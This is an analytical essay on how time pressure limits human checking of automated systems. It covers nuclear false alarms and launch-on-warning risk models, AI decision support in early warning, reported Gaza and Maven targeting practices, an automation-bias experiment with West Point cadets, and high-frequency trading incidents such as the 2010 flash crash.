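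The alarm over the Norwegian rocket went higher up the chain of command. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights, but on Russian radar it looked like a possible Trident missile from an American submarine. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Barrett and his co-authors count this as the equivalent of a missile attack conference, a stage that American officers had never reached, though some specialists on Russian forces doubt that it was so serious. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews, who would have been helped more by that message than by a better radar.

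### How many alarms outlast the deadline

An alarm is most dangerous if officers are still unsure whether it is real at the last moment when they could respond. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, built a mathematical model to estimate how often this would happen.

A simplified version needs three numbers. Let λ be the number of alarms a year, τ the average time people take to resolve one, and *T* the time between the alarm and the last useful moment, which has to cover both checking and deliberating. Suppose that an unresolved alarm is equally likely to be resolved in any given minute, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it is still unresolved after *T* minutes is then e^(−*T*/τ), so the expected number of unresolved alarms a year is

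λe^(−*T*/τ)

With invented values of 10 alarms a year (λ), 2 minutes to resolve one (τ) and 10 minutes available (*T*), the expected rate is 0.067 unresolved alarms a year, or one every 15 years. If a better sensor halves the resolution time to 1 minute, the rate drops to 0.0005, or one in about 2,200 years. But if the same improvement also leads to twice as many alarms and a posture that leaves half as much time, the rate rises to 0.13, twice the original. Nearly all of the increase comes from the lost time, because doubling the alarms only doubles the rate, while halving *T* from 10 minutes to 5 multiplies it by about 150.

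Modellers often distinguish two versions of launch on warning. In the narrow version, leaders may launch on evidence from one kind of sensor. In the other, called launch under attack, they wait for a second kind to confirm it. Barrett and his co-authors use best guesses from Wallace and colleagues, in which American leaders have 20.25 minutes against ICBMs in the narrow version and 15.25 if they wait for confirmation. Against missiles from a nearby submarine, they have 3.25 minutes in the narrow version and effectively none if they wait.

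The risk therefore depends heavily on the type of attack an alarm resembles. NORAD evaluated 78 possible threats in 1979. At that rate, and with an average resolution time of 3.5 minutes, the middle of the published range, about one alarm every four years would outlast the narrow deadline if every alarm looked like ICBMs. If every alarm looked like submarine missiles, 31 a year would. The chance of at least one such alarm during a month-long crisis would be about 2% in the first case and more than 90% in the second. Wallace and colleagues concluded that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would have about a 50% chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis.

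In her master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, had criticised an earlier model by two of the same authors because it counted every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation was automatic if the alarm lasted past the deadline. She also thought the growing number of conferences reflected more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules on when to hold a conference. In her own model, however, accidental war was unlikely under launch under attack but significantly more likely under the narrow version, which supported part of the worry.

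The formula also seems to fit long alarms poorly. If alarms last 3.5 minutes on average, it implies that only about one in 9,000 should last 32 minutes. Yet the conference on 3 June 1980 lasted that long, in a period with about 150 such alarms. Either long alarms are more common than the formula implies, or the official end of an alarm is a poor guide to when officers stopped believing it. The second is more likely here, since the officers had doubts within minutes. Other serious alarms also lasted longer than average. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) describes a seven-minute alarm caused by a computer error at a single radar. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes another, in which officers needed five minutes to establish that real Soviet test missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

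Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) extended this work in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* to estimate the chance that either the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. They combined alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 with estimates of how often crises occur, how quickly officers resolve alarms, and how likely leaders are to launch. They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for each.

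| Assumption | Median yearly chance | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

These ranges run from a small danger to a serious one. The weakest input is the probability that leaders would launch once an alarm reached them. The only case from a calm period was Yeltsin's, and he did not launch, from which the method derives an average launch probability of one in three. There was no case from a crisis, so the model gives equal weight to every probability from 0 to 100%, which averages one in two. If the true probabilities were a tenth of these averages, the final estimates would be roughly a tenth as large.

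If the risk of nuclear war were 2% a year, there would still be a 46% chance of getting through the 38 years from 1975 to 2012 without one, so the absence of a war doesn't rule out a risk that high. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give the exact figures less weight than the ranges and trends.

### Did sensors cause the scares or end them?

In about half of the main cases, a sensor detected something real (the moon, a falling rocket body, sunlight on clouds or a research rocket) and people or computers misread it. The three alarms at NORAD in November 1979 and June 1980 began in the computers and communication lines between the sensors and the commanders. The sensors were working and detected no missiles, which was the best evidence that none were coming.

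Fast, independent sensing therefore did much to end the American alarms. Satellites and one type of radar sent their data straight to all four command posts, so officers could compare it with NORAD's version almost at once. Without these direct feeds, officers might have taken much longer to dismiss the November simulation. In the 1978 case, the radar at fault was one of the last that an incoming missile would pass, and Odom thought an attack very unlikely from the start.

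The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree also screens out most false signals. Suppose that satellites produce 70 false signals a year and radars 10, and that each signal lasts four minutes (all invented figures). A satellite signal and a radar signal would be expected to overlap about once in 94 years (70 × 10 × 8 minutes, divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year). Officers who acted on either sensor alone would face 80 false signals a year.

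The calculation fails if the two sensors share a cause of error. A simulation that fed false data into the satellite and radar displays together would have passed the test, and designers of a training simulation would have good reason to include both. The calculation also fails if officers change the rule. Blair, quoted in the appendix by Barrett and his co-authors, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and that any two were enough for high confidence. In a tense enough crisis, the intelligence would already count as one of the two, so one faulty sensor could be the second. NORAD might even count a sensor failing without explanation as a sign of attack. The invented system would then produce six or seven false signals in a month-long crisis, and officers would have to dismiss each without the usual second check.

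For this reason, the calm outcomes of 1979 and 1980 are only moderately reassuring. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the June incidents brought the country close to unleashing nuclear war. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven makes the same case, noting that officers have never held a missile attack conference. GAO, however, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because starting a bomber's engines is a premature reaction but far from launching a missile. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officers might have gone further if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thinks defence officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed.

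Human doubt can also lead officers to dismiss a genuine warning. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not make officers ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had dismissed the June data, and wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals.

### Giving up launch on warning

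Odom proposed cancelling the launch-under-attack option in 1979. He thought warning systems were "just not good enough" to confirm an attack on American missiles. He also doubted that a quick launch would achieve much, since it would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) that keeping missiles ready for rapid launch greatly increases the risk of a mistaken attack and brings no appreciable benefit. George W. Bush criticised high alert as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither president ended the posture.

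Defenders of launch on warning reply that it helps to prevent a deliberate attack. In 1970 Brown, then an arms negotiator, argued that the possibility of a quick launch made an attack on the Minuteman fields "relatively risky and unattractive". Without that possibility, a Soviet planner could count on destroying many of the missiles in their silos. Ronald Reagan sought to keep this benefit in his directive on nuclear planning, under which the United States was to leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it would do, without relying irrevocably on launch on warning.

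Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has suggested that each side secretly take its missiles off alert part of the time. This would reduce the danger from a false alarm, which depends on what a country's own forces are ready to do. It would also preserve this kind of deterrence, which depends on what the opponent believes, because an attacker could never count on finding the missiles unready. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the median yearly risk falls from 0.9% to 0.7% if one country does this half the time, and to 0.5% if both do. But because the reduction is secret, it can't reassure the other side's officers, who would be as worried about a surprise attack as before.

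In the same model, moving missile submarines away from the other country's coast reduces the risk more, to 0.5% if one country does it credibly and 0.3% if both do. The missiles could still reach their targets, but they would take as long as ICBMs, so officers would have more time to resolve an alarm. This change would also leave the land-based missiles on alert, which avoids the objection about exposed silos. However, it is difficult for a country to prove where its submarines are without making them easier to destroy.

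None of these figures includes the risk of deliberate war. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), where the authors did the work, says analysts should study that risk before anyone recommends the changes. In the model, both countries would avoid about 0.4 percentage points of risk a year if they lowered their alert half the time. Assuming a deliberate war and a war caused by a false alarm are equally bad, the policy would do harm overall only if it weakened deterrence enough to raise the yearly risk of deliberate attack by more than that.

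The risk of giving up launch on warning depends largely on what a country could still retaliate with after losing its silos. The United States could lose every land-based missile and still retaliate from its submarines. According to the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, Russia's missile submarines had kept to fairly limited patrol areas in the years before 2012. A larger share of Russia's retaliation would then have depended on land-based missiles, so giving up launch on warning would have been riskier for Russia than for the United States.

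## Checking a machine's answer when time is short

American officers dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing a computer's output with readings from the individual sensors. An AI system could combine those readings and report an attack sooner, but people would still have to decide whether to believe it. If deciding takes longer than checking the old equipment did, the extra time could cancel out all the time the machine saved.

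### Why faster analysis might save nothing

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) raises this objection to using AI in nuclear early warning. The paper discusses decision-support systems, which give people assessments or recommendations but formally leave the choice to them.

Tests of an AI warning system show how often it is right on average, but not whether the current alarm is correct. Since one false detection could start a nuclear war, officers would have to examine every alarm, however good the system's record. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, who look for inputs that fool these systems, have found many such mistakes, and nobody can rule out similar ones in a warning system. Before they believe a reported attack, officers may also want to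 know why the software reported it, and modern AI systems are so opaque that finding out takes time, if it is possible at all.

In the base example, faster software raised the time to deliberate from 10 minutes to 13. But if officers spend 8 minutes checking the output instead of 4, they have *D* = 20 − (2 + 1 + 8) = 9 minutes to deliberate, one less than with the slow software. The faster software saves 3 minutes of processing, so it helps only if it adds less than 3 minutes of checking, which puts the break-even point at 7 minutes of checking in total.

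Those numbers are invented, and Amoroso and colleagues don't offer measured ones. They claim only that the extra checking may take as much time as the faster sensing saves, or more. Whether it does depends on how much more checking AI needs than the equipment it replaces, and their three reasons for expecting more are not equally strong. One reason is that AI makes rare errors, but older equipment makes them too. A radar can mistake the moon for missiles, so officers already check every alarm.

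Unfamiliar errors are a better reason than opaque software to expect longer checks. Officers can learn what sunlight on clouds looks like, but they can't prepare in the same way for a mistake nobody has seen before. Opacity is a problem mainly when officers have no other way to test the software's answer. If a radar also detects the missiles, they don't need to know how the software found them in the satellite data.

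### Three ways to shorten the checking

Some checking can happen while people do other things. In Blair's timetable, officers need about five minutes to reach the president and the advisers, and the warning teams could keep checking meanwhile. In the base example, leaders who joined as soon as the software reported an attack, at minute 3, would have 17 minutes before the deadline. For the first eight minutes, they wouldn't know whether the attack was real. They could review their options then, but could hardly settle on one. Starting early also has risks if people do more than talk. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines while officers were still working out that the warning was false.

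Software can do some of the checking too. A program could compare NORAD's outgoing messages with the direct sensor data in a fraction of a second, and in 1980 it might have stopped the false numbers from reaching anyone's screen. But a second program helps only with mistakes it doesn't share. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detection program mistakes one in every 1,000 cloud reflections for an attack, and that a checking program lets through 1% of those mistakes. If the two err independently, one reflection in 100,000 will get past both. But if the checker always repeats a tenth of the detector's mistakes because both learned from the same images, and lets through 1% of the rest, about one in 9,200 will. Officers who suspected this would want to check the second program as well.

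Engineers can also test a system long before a crisis by running it silently alongside the existing warning teams and comparing the results. If an AI system had run alongside NORAD's officers for the 18 months to June 1980 without falsely reporting an attack, statisticians could say with 95% confidence only that its true rate was below about three false alarms per 18 months, or two a year. Even a perfect record would therefore not justify skipping the checks.

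The trial would also cover only the conditions that occurred during it, which might not include a new type of rocket or an opponent trying to fool the software. The trial could still shorten later checks. If the system made mistakes only when the sun was low over the missile fields, for example, officers could look up the sun's position in seconds.

So AI may still give leaders more time in early warning, despite the objection. But unless the software also makes checking faster, they can gain at most the minutes saved on processing. Gaining even that much would require preparation before any missiles are launched.

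### Deadlines that commanders set

A missile's flight time limits how long anyone has to respond to it. Amoroso and colleagues call this an inherent scarcity of time, and contrast it with scarcity that an organisation induces, when commanders expect people to work at the machine's pace. A reviewer may have only 30 seconds because a missile is close, or because 100 more files are waiting. In the second case, a commander can give the reviewer more time by assigning more reviewers or accepting fewer decisions.

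Their main example of induced scarcity is Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, in which the military used two systems, the Gospel and Lavender. Most of what outsiders know about how people used them comes from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

The Gospel marks buildings as targets. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, published in November 2023, quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, as saying that the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the machine produced 100 a day during an 11-day operation in 2021. This comparison exaggerates what the software did, because it compares slow years with a war and because the army had also created a targeting unit with hundreds of staff in 2019. But officers told the magazine that the air force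 had run out of worthwhile targets during the 2014 and 2021 operations, and by 2023 a senior official said that the military could generate targets faster than it attacked them.

Human review then became the slow step. One member of the targeting unit said that "there is no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

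In *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be an active militant, by comparing data about them with data about known militants. People above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak, the list of potential targets included 37,000 people, most of them junior.

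In earlier wars, officers marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes. They cross-checked the evidence against each one by hand, which was feasible for a few dozen people. About two weeks into this war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that 90% were correct. After that, the officers said, the army no longer required anyone to examine the evidence on each person. One of them described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

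The army had, in effect, done its checking in advance. The sample gave a reasonable estimate of the average error rate. If it included 400 people (an invented figure), the true rate was probably between 7% and 13%. But the sample couldn't show which of the remaining names were wrong. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who did not belong to the groups' military wings.

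The estimate also applied only to the threshold that staff had tested. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. The error rate was probably higher at those times, but the original sample could not be used to work out by how much. Sylvia (2025) explains that, with an accurate system, a high threshold for identifying a target reduces deaths from mistaken identity, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

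A 20-second check that the target was male would have missed most of the errors that the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives, men who shared a name with a militant, or people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Spending a minute on the same check would not have helped. But the staff who examined the sample found the errors in it, so a proper review of the evidence could evidently catch at least some.

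The army probably had time for a fuller review. If 100 analysts had each worked ten hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people and finished in 37 days. At 20 seconds per person, they would have finished in about two hours. These staffing figures are invented, though the targeting unit had hundreds of staff. The military reported striking 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days of the war, and at that rate the same analysts would have had more than two hours for each target.

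Some of the deadlines were real. A man who comes home at night may leave in the morning, and Abraham reports that the army sometimes bombed a house after the target had left. The check that a target was home therefore had to be quick and had to come last, but analysts could have checked whether he was a militant days or weeks earlier.

Two of the officers defended the system. One said a junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time, because "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". The other, B., trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B. has a point about grieving reviewers, but it supports ranking people by machine, which the army could have done while still examining the evidence. The first officer's defence holds only if mistakes do little harm. According to two of Abraham's sources, the army allowed strikes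 on junior militants that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, so a single wrong name could lead to many deaths.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces reject most of this. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) called it "completely false" that AI selects targets autonomously or that the army uses these tools to strike unlawfully. It says the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and that the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion. It also says an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

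The IDF is describing its rules and Abraham's sources are describing what they did, so both could be telling the truth. The military has not said how long reviews took or how often they found mistakes. Some earlier official remarks fit poorly with its denial. In November 2023, an IDF spokesperson said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year, the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions.

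Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets. They worry more about the second kind because it lets people hand over the judgment about whom to kill. Much of the dispute is about which kind Lavender is. Its role may have changed during the war, since Abraham's sources said it was only an auxiliary tool until the army approved its lists.

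The 20-second figure is among the weaker parts of the story. In Abraham's article it comes from one officer, although +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later attributed it to officers in general. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders required in a target. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly said that if things were going wrong, "it's because human beings have the wrong rules" (The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024)).

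These objections weaken the stopwatch figure more than the idea of induced scarcity. In Abraham's account too, commanders set the threshold, dropped the individual checks and demanded more targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch says in *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm* that it has not been possible to document when and where the army used them.

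### Maven and the war with Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other machine learning to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. They also say it made targeting 100 times faster, but that figure may describe the saving in labour, since the 2003 cell had about 100 times as many people.

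A smaller staff could mean less checking. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each target gets a hundredth of the human attention. That would do no harm if the software had taken over searching images and copying data between systems, and people still spent as much time judging the results. It would be more worrying if they also spent less time checking.

In the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Kahn and colleagues take this from a Bloomberg report published in March 2026, early in the war. The faster delivery of information suggests that *p* fell sharply. To tell whether commanders used the saved time to think or to strike more targets,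 we would need figures for how long they spent on each target and how often they rejected one. The number of strikes suggests that at least some of the time was used to speed up the campaign.

### Cadets, the public and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment on automation bias, the over-reliance on machines that Army training had encouraged in Patriot crews. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. These people came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022.

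Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with limits of 10 or 7 seconds and some features hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing. To measure automation bias, they looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer.

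| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures account for differences such as age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The adjusted figures are roughly twice those in the row above, mainly because they exclude rounds with correct advice.

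Kahn and colleagues read the last row as evidence of the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine. The crew of the Vincennes did this in a real crisis when they ignored correct altitude readings. But the percentages in the table probably exaggerate the cadets' aversion. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in 44% of them, there would be 519 easier rounds with advice, almost exactly the number analysed. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as rejecting good advice.

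The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. People were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets knew more about AI, were more likely to have studied science or engineering, and took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at the task. During practice they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what one would expect from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap in automation bias, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill.

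Training may still have helped. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time against 4.6%), while this made little difference to the public. People who have learned to ask how reliable a system is should respond as the cadets did. But knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the result. Once the researchers separated cadets from the public, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

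Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study found that people with a little background in AI relied on it too much, while those with more background judged it better. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. A short course might therefore do more harm than good. Expertise was also rare. Only 25 of the 9,000 adults answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

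Accurate machines can make people worse at checking. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The total number of errors can still fall. Suppose reviewers catch half the mistakes of a system that is wrong 10% of the time, but only a tenth of the mistakes of one that is wrong 1% of the time. Uncaught mistakes fall from 5% of cases to 0.9%. That is a clear improvement for most purposes, but in nuclear warning one mistake may be too many, and reviewers of the more accurate system would have only a one in ten chance of catching it.

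### Whether haste causes the mistakes

Neither survey shows how much harm haste does, because everyone worked under a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and Kahn and colleagues did not measure the effect of the limit separately. An experimenter who wanted to measure it would show people the same aircraft with the same advice, randomly assign them different amounts of time, and count how often they followed wrong advice.

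Amoroso and colleagues give a reason to expect haste to matter, drawing on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower analysis. Under a deadline, people tend to accept whatever comes to mind first, and a name on a machine's list is easier to see than the evidence that might clear that person. People's later judgments also tend to stay close to the first answer they see. The cadets in the aircraft experiment answered before they saw any advice, which may have protected them. Officers who see a machine's recommendation first could be easier to mislead.

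The reviewers in Gaza were under other pressures besides time. The officers said their superiors rewarded them for output, lowered the threshold and treated Lavender's list almost as an order. Amoroso and colleagues add that officers can blame the machine if they accept its advice, but will take the blame personally if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong. Any of these pressures could produce careless approvals even with an hour for each target. The reports therefore show that quick reviews and errors occurred together, and that fuller checks of the sample found errors the quick ones would have missed. They don't show how many errors extra time alone would have prevented.

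A quick check can also be a good one. Petrov rejected a false warning partly because ground radars had detected nothing. Kahn and colleagues summarise design research that points the same way: the tools that best reduce automation bias make people verify an answer independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. If so, it may be better to give officers a second source of evidence than to have them use scarce minutes to read the software's explanation of its reasoning.

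Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems to slow people down before the most serious decisions. A targeting staff could do that now, for example by having each analyst record a judgment of the evidence before seeing the machine's rating, though this would mean fewer strikes a day. A nuclear warning team can't slow the missiles, so the designers of its warning system have to decide in peacetime which checks are worth the minutes they take.

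## Automated trading and market halts

Unlike a nuclear warning team, a stock exchange can halt trading while people work out what is happening. It needs this power because programs now do most of the trading. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) reports that high-frequency traders, the firms with the fastest programs, account for roughly 80% of trading by value in a sample of shares on Euronext, a European exchange group. Their programs detect a price change, analyse it and send an order before a person could notice the change. People decide beforehand, when they write the programs, or afterwards, when something has gone wrong.

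### Why being first matters more than being early

An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each stock. It fills the offer with the best price first and, if prices are equal, the one that arrived first. Many offers come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread.

Suppose a market maker is offering shares at £10.00 when the price of a related investment jumps, making the shares worth £10.02 (invented figures). The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while five rivals send orders to accept it. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first gets the 2p. All six firms see the same public price at the same moment and draw the same obvious conclusion. If each halved its reaction time, the same firm would still win.

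In a trading race, an earlier signal helps a firm only if its rivals don't have it, whereas a flood warning that comes an hour earlier helps a town even if the next town gets one too. Each firm's order has to arrive before its fastest rival's, so when one firm speeds up, everyone else's deadline moves earlier, as it did for the two mining companies.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compares a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which trades in Chicago, with a fund that tracks the same index and trades near New York. Whenever one price moved before the other, a fast firm could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted about 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 in 2011, yet the profit from each one barely changed. Competition normally shrinks such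 profits, but according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), here it only raised the speed a firm needed to collect them. That speed could be expensive. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private cable that cost $300 million in 2010. It cut about three milliseconds from the round trip between Chicago and New York.

Later measurements are in microseconds, or millionths of a second. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015. These include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which public data leave out, so they show who lost each race. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and these races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds.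 A person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a light, at least 20,000 times as long. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it first.

The average race was worth about £2, but races together cost other investors about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They used records of failed messages, which few researchers can see. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) used public data and found that orders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange also arrive within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the public data can't rule out that traders were reacting to the previous trade, or that the exchange was releasing orders in groups.

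Fast programs have also saved investors money. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites early evidence that automated trading narrowed spreads and made prices more informative. But most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, as Aquilina and colleagues note, before firms were racing over microseconds. Investors have probably gained much more from automation than from the last few milliseconds of speed. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, according to the 2026 review. They would all be better off if nobody paid for more speed, but any firm that stopped alone would lose its races.

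### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down about 4% fell another 5 or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated together. Their findings, published through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, give this sequence for the main S&P 500 futures contract, in New York time:

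- At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares.
- From 2:41 high-frequency traders, who had bought some of these contracts, began selling them again. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
- Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell another 1.7%.
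- At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.
- At 2:45:33 trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

The fund company had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. That rule makes sense if high volume means many buyers. That day, much of the volume came from fast firms passing the same contracts back and forth, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

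The importance of this one order is disputed. The exchange pointed out that the order made up less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out, and the program sold more than half of the contracts after the price had turned. In 2015 US prosecutors also charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that day that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty.

The price hit its low just as the pause began, which is good evidence that the pause helped, though a single case can't prove it. Five seconds is too short for anyone to deliberate, so if the pause worked, it did so by interrupting the selling and letting other traders' systems post new offers to buy. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event. People would then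 need to find out whether the news was true, which takes longer than posting new offers.

In individual shares, some people did get time to think, and prices got worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong and how much the firm stood to lose. Each firm's pause was sensible, but the exchanges stayed open. With so many market makers gone, some sell orders met only placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, including some at a penny a share. The exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

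Pauses that firms took separately left the market with almost no buyers, while a five-second pause for everyone was followed by a recovery. A firm that stops to verify protects itself but can make things worse for those still trading.

### False headlines

Trading programs process news as well as prices. The news agency Thomson Reuters sold a service that scanned 50,000 news sources, picked out who had done what, where and when, and turned this information into code in less than a millisecond, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. Clients' programs then weighted each word and source. Many simply counted positive and negative words.

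At 1:07:50 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 143 points, or 1%, within about two minutes. KQED reported a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. The agency soon announced the hack, and the Dow had fully recovered by 1:18.

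Machines may not have started this sell-off, although people often cite it as a false alarm that machines acted on. Fortune (2013) quotes Eric Hunsader, who ran a market research firm, as saying that the first high-frequency trades came 15 seconds after the tweet. A program reacting to the words would have needed only milliseconds. Hunsader thought people sold first and programs followed the falling price. Others disagreed, including Adam Sussman, an analyst who doubted that professionals would sell large amounts on one tweet without looking for a second report from another agency. In both accounts, programs made the fall faster, but in Hunsader's they only had to react to falling prices, not to the tweet.

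The incident also shows why a fast trader may have little reason to check a report. Someone who sold at once and bought back two minutes later would have gained nearly 1%, even though the report was false. Someone who spent those two minutes checking, then gave up and sold at the bottom, would have lost about as much. A pension fund, which had no deadline, would have lost nothing by waiting ten minutes. Fast traders had a deadline only because they were competing with each other.

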